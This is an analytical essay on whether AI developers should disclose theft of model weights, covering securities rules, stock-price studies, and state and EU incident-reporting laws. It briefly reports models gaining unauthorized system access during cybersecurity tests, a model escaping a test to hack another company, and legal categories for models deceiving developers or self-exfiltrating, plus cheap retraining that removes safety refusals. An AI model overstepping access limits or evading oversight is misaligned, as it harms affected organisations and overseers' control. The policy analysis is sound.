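Developers protect their models partly through the service that customers use, where they can screen requests, keep records and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. These safeguards do not apply to someone who runs a stolen copy, and the thief can also retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to retrain Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B and undo its safety training, and Yang and colleagues got a similar result with about a hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that prevention alone isn't reliable once weights are public.

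People who rely on the developer's safeguards need to know that those safeguards no longer apply to everyone. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA might do so more strictly if it learned that someone was running a capable biology model that would not refuse harmful requests. Software makers might hurry to fix flaws that a leaked model could find, and banks might expect more convincing fraud.

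The warning's value depends on the model. LLaMA had few safeguards, so its application form provided most of the protection. The senators reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note asking a person for money while posing as their son, but LLaMA wrote it. Other developers may have removed dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learned it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defenses added later. A thief would gain less from such a model, so a warning about it would be less urgent.

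A careful announcement can help defenders more than thieves, because they need somewhat different facts. A bank, for example, wants to know which model has leaked and what it can do without its safeguards. It has little use for the thief's name or the details of the break-in, which another thief would most like to have. The announcement can still help thieves, because describing what the model can do also shows why someone would want it.

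### One copy or many

Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends largely on how many people already have the model. A simple calculation shows why. Let *h* be the harm that the present holder will do, and *H* the additional harm if the model spreads widely. Let *q* be the chance that it spreads if the developer says nothing, and *q′* the chance if the developer announces the theft. Let *r* be the share of all this harm that defenders can prevent if they are warned. The expected harm is then

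*h* + *qH* if the developer stays silent, and

(1 − *r*)(*h* + *q′H*) if it announces the theft.

Once the weights are on 4chan, *q* and *q′* are both 1. Meta's refusal to confirm the leak, for example, didn't stop anyone from getting LLaMA. An announcement can't cause a spread that has already happened, so it reduces the harm if defenders can make any use of the warning. A developer may still have reasons to stay silent, such as a police investigation, but preventing proliferation isn't a good one.

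If one thief holds the only stolen copy, an announcement might make things worse by making the weights more likely to spread. Suppose the thief alone would do harm *h*, wide circulation would add ten times as much, and the chance of circulation is 10 percent under silence and 15 percent after an announcement. The expected harm is then 2*h* under silence and 2.5*h*(1 − *r*) after an announcement, where *r* is the share of the harm that defenders prevent because they were warned. For the announcement to break even, defenders would have to prevent a fifth of the harm, or three-fifths if publicity raised the chance of circulation to 40 percent. Preventing three-fifths might be possible for some kinds of fraud, but it seems hard for a biological attack.

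These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on the thief. Publicity is most harmful when the thief is a criminal looking for buyers. A state that keeps its copy secret for its own use has little reason to sell it, even if the theft is reported. The numbers also change with time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones. As downloadable models catch up with a particular stolen model, *H* shrinks, and so does the reason for silence. The calculation also leaves out private warnings, which might help some defenders without publicizing the theft.

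A developer that stays silent is relying on no one else getting the weights from the thief. The weights could spread overnight, as Miqu's same-day appearance on two websites suggests, so the developer would be wise to have a public warning ready.

### What the three leaks can't settle

The NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaks are weak evidence that developers worry too much about proliferation. Mensch confirmed his company's leak and nothing terrible followed, but the model was already on Hugging Face and 4chan, where everyone who wanted it could get it. We therefore can't infer from his post what happens when a developer announces a theft and only one person has the weights. None of the three leaks put a frontier model with serious safeguards into criminal hands, so they also provide little evidence about how much harm that would do.

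The public record is likely to contain more cases where secrecy failed than cases where it worked. The public knows about these leaks because somebody posted the weights. If a thief keeps a stolen model private, outsiders will probably learn of the theft only if the developer, the thief or an investigator talks. Suppose a developer lost a model to a lone thief and told no one, and the copy never spread. That would be strong evidence for secrecy, but nobody could cite it. If the copy had spread, it might well have turned up on a public website, and the developer's silence would have looked foolish.

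## The US securities rule on cyber incidents, and what disclosure costs in the market

If a developer's shares trade on an American exchange, the law may require it to disclose the theft of its weights, even when a single thief took them quietly and the developer might prefer to tell nobody. In July 2023, three months after OpenAI's executives told their staff about the forum breach, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted a rule that requires listed companies to publicly disclose serious cyber incidents within days. Companies do this under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular financial reports.

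### From discovery to filing

The rule applies to unauthorized events on computer systems that a company owns or uses, if the events endanger those systems or the information on them. It covers break-ins by outsiders, unauthorized copying by employees and, in some cases, breaches at suppliers. It would probably not cover a leak like Miqu's, which happened outside the developer's own systems.

The company first decides whether the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. This test comes from a 1976 Supreme Court decision. The SEC expects companies to consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness as well as direct costs.

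The deadline doesn't start until the company has made this decision, so an embarrassed company might avoid making it. The rule therefore requires a decision "without unreasonable delay," and according to a law-firm analysis on JD Supra, a company can't delay the decision just because its investigation is unfinished. The SEC gives the example of an incident that affects a company's "crown jewels," where managers may know enough to call it material long before they know everything the intruder did. A frontier developer's weights clearly fit that description.

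The company then has four business days to file a report, which anyone can read on the SEC's website. If it discovers a theft on a Monday and judges it material on Thursday, the report is due the following Wednesday.

The report can be short. It has to describe the material aspects of the incident and its likely effect on the company. According to another summary on JD Supra, the final rule focuses on an incident's impact rather than its details, and the SEC dropped a proposal to make companies say whether they had fixed the problem. If important facts are still missing, the company says so and, according to the National Law Review, amends the report within four business days of learning them. A developer could probably comply by announcing that someone had copied the weights of one of its models, that it did not yet know who, and that it expected to lose some of its competitive advantage.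 This announcement would not teach another thief how to repeat the attack, but it would confirm to potential buyers that a stolen copy exists.

The rule's main weakness for AI is its materiality test, which measures importance to investors rather than to the public. The reported cost of training Gemini Ultra was trivial to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is worth trillions of dollars. Alphabet could reasonably argue that the theft of one such model was immaterial. A company that mainly builds and sells models would find that argument much harder to make. If two developers lost equally dangerous models, the rule could therefore require only the less diversified one to disclose the theft.

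### When the government can delay a report

A company can delay its report on national security or public safety grounds only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to either and notifies the SEC. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more and, in extraordinary circumstances, by up to a final 60 if the risk is to national security. After those 120 days, only the SEC can grant a further delay.

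A company that asks for a delay must still file on time if the Attorney General refuses or does not answer, according to SEC staff guidance quoted by the law firm Hunton. KPMG reports that the staff also said contacting the Justice Department does not necessarily amount to an admission that the incident was material.

Under this procedure, a listed company that wants secrecy on national-security grounds has to tell the government first. In 2023, OpenAI's executives made their national-security judgment without consulting the government.

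The law firm Wiley's summary, *SEC Adopts Controversial New Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*, calls the option to delay disclosure "very narrow." Few companies are known to have used it, though the Justice Department, which approves the delays, does not appear to publish a count. AT&T reported in July 2024 that the department had twice approved a delay before the company announced the theft of call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. F5, which makes networking equipment, reported in October 2025 that the department had approved a delay after state-backed hackers stole some of its source code. AT&T's customers learned of the theft 12 weeks after the company discovered it, and F5's learned after more than nine weeks. A delay of that length would give investigators some time to watch an intruder, but it would not keep the loss of a model secret permanently.

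Critics usually complain that the rule forces companies to disclose too early. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that companies should generally keep an ongoing incident quiet until they have contained it and fixed the vulnerability, and points out that, unlike other US incident reports, this one soon becomes public. Criminals also know about the deadline, and in November 2023, before the duty had taken effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the gang's attack. In May 2025, five banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. Repeal would remove the four-day deadline but not the general ban on misleading investors.

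The complaint is stronger when the intruder is still inside the network, because an announcement may prompt them to grab what they can or hide better. Once they have left with the weights, early publicity can still complicate an investigation, but the developer has nothing left to contain.

### What share prices show

Executives who fear disclosure often fear its effect on the share price. Economists measure that effect with event studies. They use past data to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then compare this prediction with what happened when the news came out. The difference is the abnormal return:

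abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return),

where *α* is the share's usual drift and *β* is its sensitivity to the market. Suppose a share has no drift and a *β* of 1.2. If the market rises 1 percent on the day a company announces a breach and the share falls 1 percent, the abnormal return is −2.2 percent. Averaging over many companies removes much of the unrelated news.

The early studies disagreed about how much share prices fall after a breach becomes public, and whether the type of breach matters. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) examined 43 breaches that newspapers reported between 1995 and 2000. It found only limited evidence that share prices fell overall, but they fell about 5 percent when the intruder had reached confidential data, with no significant effect otherwise. *The Effect of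 Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) studied 66 breaches and found that companies lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value, or $1.65 billion each, within two days. It found no significant difference between types of attack.

Later research mostly supports the idea that the market's reaction depends on what the attacker took. In *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (2021), Kamiya, Kang and colleagues found substantial losses when attackers obtained customers' financial information, and no significant loss otherwise. Investors also seem to have grown used to breaches. In *The Impact of Information Security Breaches* (2011), Gordon, Loeb and Zhou found smaller share-price falls for breaches after September 2001 than for earlier ones.

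The companies in these studies were mostly retailers, banks and internet businesses, and investors feared lawsuits and the loss of customers. None of the studies is about stolen AI models.

### Attacks that companies disclosed and attacks they hid

*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) is the study closest to a developer's choice between disclosing a breach and withholding it. It compares attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7 percent in the month the news came out if the company had disclosed the attack, and by about 3.6 percent if it had withheld it.

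Companies chose which attacks to hide, so the comparison doesn't show that hiding an attack makes the damage five times worse. Hiding may explain part of the difference, since investors who catch a company hiding one thing will wonder what else it has hidden.

Hidden attacks can show larger average losses than disclosed ones even if hiding an attack costs a company nothing extra. For example, a minor attack might always cost a company 0.5 percent of its value and a serious one 3.6 percent, no matter who reveals it. If companies announce nearly all the minor attacks and hide nearly all the serious ones, the average loss will be close to 0.7 percent for disclosed attacks and 3.6 percent for hidden ones. Amir and colleagues largely interpret their results this way, as evidence that managers withhold the more severe attacks. They estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already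 think there is about a 40 percent chance that one has happened.

A second selection effect works in the other direction, because the 3.6 percent figure covers only hidden attacks that later became public. An attack that stays hidden doesn't affect the share price, so the average cost of hiding an attack must be lower than 3.6 percent, perhaps much lower.

Whether silence pays therefore depends on the chance of exposure. Let *L* be the loss if the company discloses an attack, *M* the loss if it hides the same attack and someone else reveals it, and *x* the chance that someone does. Looking only at the share price, the company does better to disclose if

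*L* < *xM*.

If *L* is 0.7 percent and *M* is 3.6 percent, disclosure has a lower expected cost than silence whenever the chance of exposure is above about 19 percent. But those two figures describe different attacks. If the serious attack that cost 3.6 percent on exposure would have cost 3 percent on honest disclosure, the chance of exposure would have to be above 83 percent for disclosure to cost less. A chief executive should usually disclose under the first calculation and stay silent under the second, but the published averages aren't enough to determine which is right.

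### In dollars, for an AI developer

For a company worth $900 billion, a 0.7 percent fall in value is $6.3 billion and a 3.6 percent fall is $32.4 billion. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that Anthropic sold shares in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the same percentage falls would be $10.5 billion and $54 billion.

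Shareholders bear these losses. The company itself loses money only if it needs to sell shares, but AI developers often do. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, according to Ortutay, and will probably run out of cash quickly if it cannot raise more. It sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, and would have raised roughly $2.9 billion less if the price had been 3.6 percent lower. Companies are therefore probably most tempted to stay silent about a breach just before they raise money, which is also when new investors most need to know about it.

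A theft of weights might cost an AI developer a much larger share of its value than these averages. A developer's value depends on investors' belief that it can sell something its rivals can't match, and a thief could give the weights to a rival, whereas a retailer's competitors can't use stolen card numbers to improve their own shops. F5 is a closer comparison than most, because the hackers took source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. Its shares fell by roughly a tenth the day after the announcement. But this is only one case, and F5's customers had an extra reason to worry, since the stolen information could help someone attack them.

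There are also reasons to expect a smaller fall. A rival that openly sold a stolen model in the United States or Europe would invite lawsuits, and a state that stole one for its intelligence services might never compete for customers. The model would also become outdated quickly, and investors who expect a better one within months may not care much about losing the old one. The theft of a training method might hurt them more, but they would find its value much harder to judge.

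A fall in the developer's share price would measure only the harm to its shareholders. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, patients would suffer most of the harm. The share price would reflect that harm only as far as investors expected lawsuits, new regulation or lost sales, so a steady price would not show that the theft was harmless.

### Whether disclosure makes companies more careful

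Without disclosure, developers can have weak incentives to improve security, argues Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. A company might be hacked without the public ever finding out, so users and national security would suffer while the company faced no direct financial or reputational harm. The drawbacks of good security, however, are immediate. For example, if fewer employees can access the weights, some will find it harder to contribute. Brundage thinks that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main AI race, and that a security measure that halved the speed of research would be untenable for any of them.

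A rough calculation with invented inputs illustrates how much secrecy can weaken the incentive to invest in security. Suppose a developer worth $900 billion has a 10 percent chance each year of a serious theft that would cut its value by 3.6 percent if the public learned of it. If every theft became public, the expected loss would be $3.24 billion a year, and a security measure that halved the risk would be worth $1.62 billion a year to shareholders. If only one theft in twenty became public, the same measure would be worth $81 million a year. This calculation ignores what the thief does with the model, which may hurt the company even if nobody hears of the theft. But secrecy could plausibly make a security program that would otherwise pay for itself many times over look like a waste of money.

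Some evidence from consumer data breaches suggests that disclosure laws help. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states before and after they began requiring companies to notify people whose data had been exposed. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent on average. Part of that reduction may have come from customers who froze their credit after being notified, so the part due to companies improving their own security may have been smaller. Credit freezes also have no equivalent for stolen model weights.

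The main reply to Brundage's argument is that a penalty for disclosing breaches also discourages companies from finding them, since a company that never notices a theft has nothing to report. If executives know that each discovery may cost billions of dollars, they have less reason to pay for detailed logs or for investigators who will keep looking after an initial reassuring result. A developer that doesn't look hard may honestly believe that its weights were not stolen.

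The SEC's rule deals with only part of this problem. It forbids needless delay once a company has discovered an incident. It also requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they identify and manage cyber risks and how the board oversees them. But a company can make a mediocre process sound impressive, and the rule sets no minimum standard for detection.

That reply doesn't justify secrecy, however. A developer that can safely hide its breaches has some reason to look for them, since finding a thief early limits the damage, but it has less reason to prevent them. A better remedy would be to leave developers worse off for failing to look than for finding a breach. Outside inspectors could test whether a developer would notice someone copying its weights. Regulators could treat a company more leniently if it discovers and reports its own breach than if a journalist does. Either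 measure would work better if investors also learned to see a self-reported breach as a sign of competent security, but they currently have little way to judge how competent a developer's security is.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic now has to follow the rule, but OpenAI does not yet. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026), which let SEC staff read it months before the public could. The company publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. On November 18, Anthropic announced that the SEC had declared the registration effective that day, which is when the duty to file 8-K reports begins. Trading started the next day, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

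OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, Ortutay reports, and preparing for an offering doesn't trigger Item 1.05. If OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered tomorrow that someone had stolen their best model, and each considered the theft material, Item 1.05 would require only Anthropic to tell the public. Google and Meta have been subject to the rule since December 2023.

An offering of shares creates a separate disclosure duty, which has no four-day deadline. The company must tell buyers what is material, and they can sue if it leaves something important out. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section of Anthropic's filing at nearly 70,000 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

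Some of those words describe events that had already happened. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and saw an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. The intruders were Anthropic's own models, so these incidents provide little evidence of how well the company protects its own weights.

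Anthropic also warned investors about risks from its own models, which write a large and growing share of its code. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misaligned models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems." A model with that much access could make theft easier, as an employee could. Anthropic also told investors that insurers, perhaps even the industry as a whole, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, shareholders could bear more of the cost of a disastrous theft than they would at an ordinary company.

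A company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. In 2018, Google discovered that a bug had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+, and kept quiet about it until the *Wall Street Journal* reported it that October. Investors sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let part of the case proceed, partly because Alphabet had continued to refer investors to warnings about hypothetical risks. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI developer whose model has already been stolen therefore takes a legal risk if it tells investors only that a theft could happen.

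After disclosing the four incidents, Anthropic sold its shares for $83, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors were buying a fast-growing company and had much else to consider, so we can't infer from the price what they thought of the incidents. They might have reacted differently to news that someone else had a copy of Claude.

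## Confidential reports to government: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Under the SEC's rule, everyone learns of a serious incident at the same time. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union instead require AI developers to report incidents to a government office, which keeps the reports confidential. Such a duty could have involved the government in OpenAI's 2023 decision without a public announcement. Its value after a theft would depend on which incidents must be reported, and the three state laws don't cover most thefts.

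### What the states count as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report any "critical safety incident." New York adopted the same definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the governor signed the final version in March 2026. Illinois followed in July with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, a common state model is emerging, so California's wording now matters well beyond California.

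Each law counts four kinds of event:

- someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

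A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The theft of model weights therefore appears to be reportable to the states only once somebody gets hurt. Suppose a developer finds clear logs showing that a thief has copied its best model. It owes the states no report at that point. If someone uses the copy months later to make a poison that sickens someone, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, and the reporting deadline starts to run when the developer discovers this. But the copy is running on machines that the developer can't see, so the developer may never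 connect the illness with the theft.

There are a few narrow exceptions. If a stolen model carried out a billion-dollar cyberattack on its own, the developer would have to report the harm even if nobody was injured. A developer might also have to report a model that deceived it in order to copy out its own weights. The value of stolen weights probably doesn't count as a reportable loss, however many billions they cost, because the loss has to come from something a model did, and in a theft a person copied the file. The laws treat intangible property as property, but they exclude any fall in the value of a company's shares.

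All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover a theft of dangerous weights that hasn't hurt anyone yet, whatever the thief is about to do, because the theft isn't yet a critical safety incident. The shorter deadline seems right for such a theft, and a court might read the rule more broadly.

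The definition doesn't mention algorithmic secrets, so a breach like OpenAI's in 2023 would not be reportable in any of the three states.

It is unclear whether California meant to exclude harmless thefts. SB 53's whistleblower section has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which also includes weight thefts that result in "damage to, or loss of, property." That definition only helps identify which employees the law protects. The drafters evidently had this broader definition available but didn't use it for the company's reporting duty.

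### Who reads the report

The three laws differ more in their deadlines and recipients than in their definitions.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
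| Open to public-records requests | No | No | No |
| Anonymized summaries begin | January 2027 | January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Reporting duty in force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The agencies may pass reports to other parts of government, including federal authorities, but they don't have to. The New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* promised that the RAISE Act would expand access to incident reports, but the final text expands it to other government bodies.

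The public gets only the annual summaries, which combine incidents and omit the companies' names. The agencies must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The California Legislature justified this secrecy by finding that the confidential reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident."

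The penalties are small for the industry. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and the other two states can raise this to $3 million for repeat violations. If news of a theft cut Anthropic's value by 0.7 percent, the loss would be $10.5 billion at its listing price, about ten thousand times the maximum first fine. An executive who cared only about money and thought the agency had a 1 percent chance of leaking the report would find it cheaper to pay the fine. But the attorney general would have to sue to collect it, and a lawsuit would publicize both the incident and the failure to report it, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

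After a theft, other provisions may matter more than the reporting duty. All three laws forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company whose weights were stolen could stay silent in public, but it would take a legal risk if it kept assuring people that the weights were secure. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents, and the states can penalize them for not following it. Developers are not required to promise in their frameworks to announce any theft of weights, but if one did, the attorney general could arguably hold it to that promise.

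### Five days in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to do this. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. The duty to report comes from the Act, so it also binds companies that haven't signed the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

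Under the code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the copying of model weights out of their control, even if no one has been injured. According to the law firm BCLP, they have five days to report such a breach and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline for reporting deaths is ten days, so a company would have to report a theft that had harmed no one sooner than a fatal accident. This makes some sense, because a government that learns of a theft early might still prevent the harm.

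After the first report, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This schedule lets a company report a probable theft before it knows how far the intruder got, and correct the details later.

The code leaves some doubt about whether developers must report an ordinary theft. Its deadlines apply when the involvement of the developer's model led, directly or indirectly, to the breach. That describes a model that hacks its way out of a test better than it describes a criminal who tricks an employee into giving up a password. But the code also refers to "(self-)exfiltration" of weights, and the parentheses suggest that the drafters had both the model and human thieves in mind. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, lists the reporting criteria among the questions the code leaves unanswered. A cautious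 developer would report the theft, but one that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the code doesn't require it.

Europe's reports are also confidential. According to the code's recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the AI Office must handle them under Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets and other sensitive information. Under the recitals, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may ease companies' legal concerns. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

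If the developer in the earlier example sells its model in Europe, it would have to report Tuesday's discovery to the European Union by Sunday, but it would not have to report it to California unless someone was hurt.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another company. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026), concludes that the state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report this. Nobody was injured, so only the category for deceptive models could apply, and it was uncertain whether the incident met every part of that category's definition.

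Their main objection is that the laws make reporting depend on conclusions that often can't be reached without a report. A company must report deception only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, but investigators often can't tell whether it does until they have the facts that a report would supply. The physical-harm conditions have a similar defect. If the government hears only about disasters that kill people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property, most reports will cover events it already knows about from the news.

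Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This is rather vague as a legal test. Company lawyers would struggle to decide which events were "unexpected" enough to report, and a nervous company might report so many that officials missed the important ones. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators refine the rules over time, which helps, but companies would still need clear triggers at the start.

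Model theft is one of the clearer triggers for a report, and Arnold and Llerena say developers should have to report it even when it causes no harm. The states could nearly achieve this by deleting the words "that results in death or bodily injury." They would then need another limit, because "unauthorized access" could include an engineer who opens another team's folder. A rule covering any unauthorized copying of a frontier model's weights out of the developer's control would avoid most of that problem. It should produce very few reports, all of them about incidents the government would want to know about.

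Arnold and Llerena also complain that officials would learn very little from the required summaries. They say officials would need to know, for example, how the company discovered the breach, how long that took, whether there had been earlier warnings and whether the danger was continuing. After a theft of weights, officials would presumably also want to know what the model can do without its safeguards and whether other developers have the same weakness. A "short and plain statement" could omit all of this and still comply. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have investigative powers, since no form written in advance can cover everything that will matter in a particular incident.

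Requiring detailed reports can conflict with requiring fast ones, especially while engineers are still trying to contain a breach. The article suggests sending a simple notice first and the full account after the emergency, which is roughly how the European code works.

### Getting the report to someone who can use it

A report of a stolen model is of limited use to a state emergency agency, which can't search foreign networks for the model or put pressure on the government that took it. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on serious national-security risks and want states to pass on what they learn. They also point out that the AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with countries that have agreed to protect it. The US government might therefore learn from the Commission that an American developer's model was stolen.

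California and Illinois expressly permit their agencies to send incident reports to the federal government, which qualifies Arnold and Llerena's complaint that some states restrict sharing. The permission doesn't expressly include the information they are worried about, the quarterly assessments of risk from companies' internal use of their models. For a theft that did count as a critical safety incident, the larger problem is that nobody has to pass on the report.

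The state agencies have some experience with cybersecurity. New York's Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents for years, and California's Office of Emergency Services runs the state's cybersecurity center as well as its response to fires and earthquakes. They may handle a stolen password competently, but judging what someone could do with a stolen biology model takes a different skill.

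*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an earlier proposal, tried to match each piece of information to the people who need it. Developers would tell only the government about their training methods, hardware and upcoming models. They would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with the government, other developers and independent experts. These reports would also cover near misses, meaning incidents that could have done harm but didn't. To receive other companies' reports, a developer would have to contribute its own, so that it couldn't benefit from the system while keeping quiet about its own failures.

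This proposal explicitly covers stolen weights. Complete reports of outside breaches, unauthorized access to weights, and leaks by insiders or business partners would go to all three groups of recipients, even if no one had been injured.

Giving competitors the complete report seems too generous, though. The same proposal reserves a developer's list of known hardware and software vulnerabilities for government, presumably because the list would help an attacker. A full account of a break-in would reveal which vulnerability the intruder used and what the company's defenses missed. Other developers need to know the attacker's methods to check their own systems, but they don't need a full description of the victim's network. Kolt and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that incident reports should leave out a model's architecture and training methods. Reports could also leave out details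 of the victim's security that don't help anyone else defend themselves.

They also say that a government body receiving these reports needs the ability to keep secrets, technical expertise, the authority and resources to act, and enough independence to be impartial. They say governments still have to develop this combination. New York and Illinois fund some of it by charging large developers fees. But an agency that rarely receives a report will get little practice.

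### Why keep the reports secret

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies will tell the government more if it keeps their reports private. Kolt and colleagues list the deterrents to reporting, including damage to a developer's reputation, lawsuits and the fear that competitors won't report their own incidents. A company that expects publicity will have its lawyers edit the report before submitting it, whereas its engineers may be willing to admit to a few officials in private that they don't know how the thief got in.

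Aviation provides some support for this. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, and it publishes what it learns without naming the people involved. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalize people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. This confidentiality helps officials hear about problems they would otherwise never discover. But when a plane crashes, a separate agency investigates and publishes its findings, including the name of the airline. By this analogy, a failed attempt to steal weights belongs in the confidential system, but a successful theft looks more like a crash, even before the stolen model causes any harm, because the developer can't get the copy back.

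The other two arguments concern what a public report would reveal. Developers worry about exposing trade secrets to competitors, and California's legislature worried about hampering the response to an incident or endangering the public. Both are good reasons to withhold a description of the network, the stolen training method or the investigators' next step, but weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a theft took place. That fact is not much of a trade secret, and disclosing it helps other attackers and buyers mainly before the weights have spread.

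The argument about candor also applies more to the details of a theft than to the fact that it happened. A legislature can require a company to report that someone copied its weights, and punish it if it doesn't, but it is much harder to require a company to be frank about its own mistakes. This suggests keeping the engineers' account of what went wrong confidential while allowing the government to eventually announce the theft.

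### What secrecy costs

Confidential reporting does little for public trust, since outsiders still can't tell whether a developer's silence means that nothing happened. They now have to trust the government as well as the developer. If a company sends a misleading report, the people best able to spot the problem may never see it. Arnold and Llerena make this point about the July 2026 incident, which academics, bloggers and employees of rival companies helped to analyze because OpenAI had described it publicly. They also note that companies that disclose incidents voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that don't, which discourages openness and is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory for everyone.

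The public can't check the agency either. Officials might read a report about stolen weights, decide that another department should handle it and forget to pass it on. They might also be reluctant to embarrass a company that employs thousands of people in the state. Nobody outside the company and the government would know about the warning. If the stolen model later helped someone attack a hospital, both the company and the agency would have reasons to keep the report hidden.

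Whistleblowers provide a partial check on companies that hide thefts. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An engineer could use this provision to report a concealed theft that met one of those conditions. It doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's breach.

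Confidential reports are also valuable to thieves. Kolt and colleagues warn that criminals could intercept the information or that its intended recipients could misuse it. In January 2024, intruders got into a system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept security plans for chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that they had taken any, but had to warn companies that the plans might have been exposed. A short report is safer to store than a detailed one, so Arnold and Llerena's wish for better information conflicts with the need to protect it. The best compromise may be for a government agency to inspect the most sensitive evidence at the developer's office and keep only its own conclusions.

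### Publishing later, or publishing less

The annual summaries are meant to give the public some information without exposing any company, but under the present definitions they will include very little about thefts. Several developers could have lost their best models and a summary could still report no critical safety incidents involving weights, as long as nobody had been hurt or the companies hadn't traced an injury to the theft. Readers could easily find such a summary more reassuring than they should.

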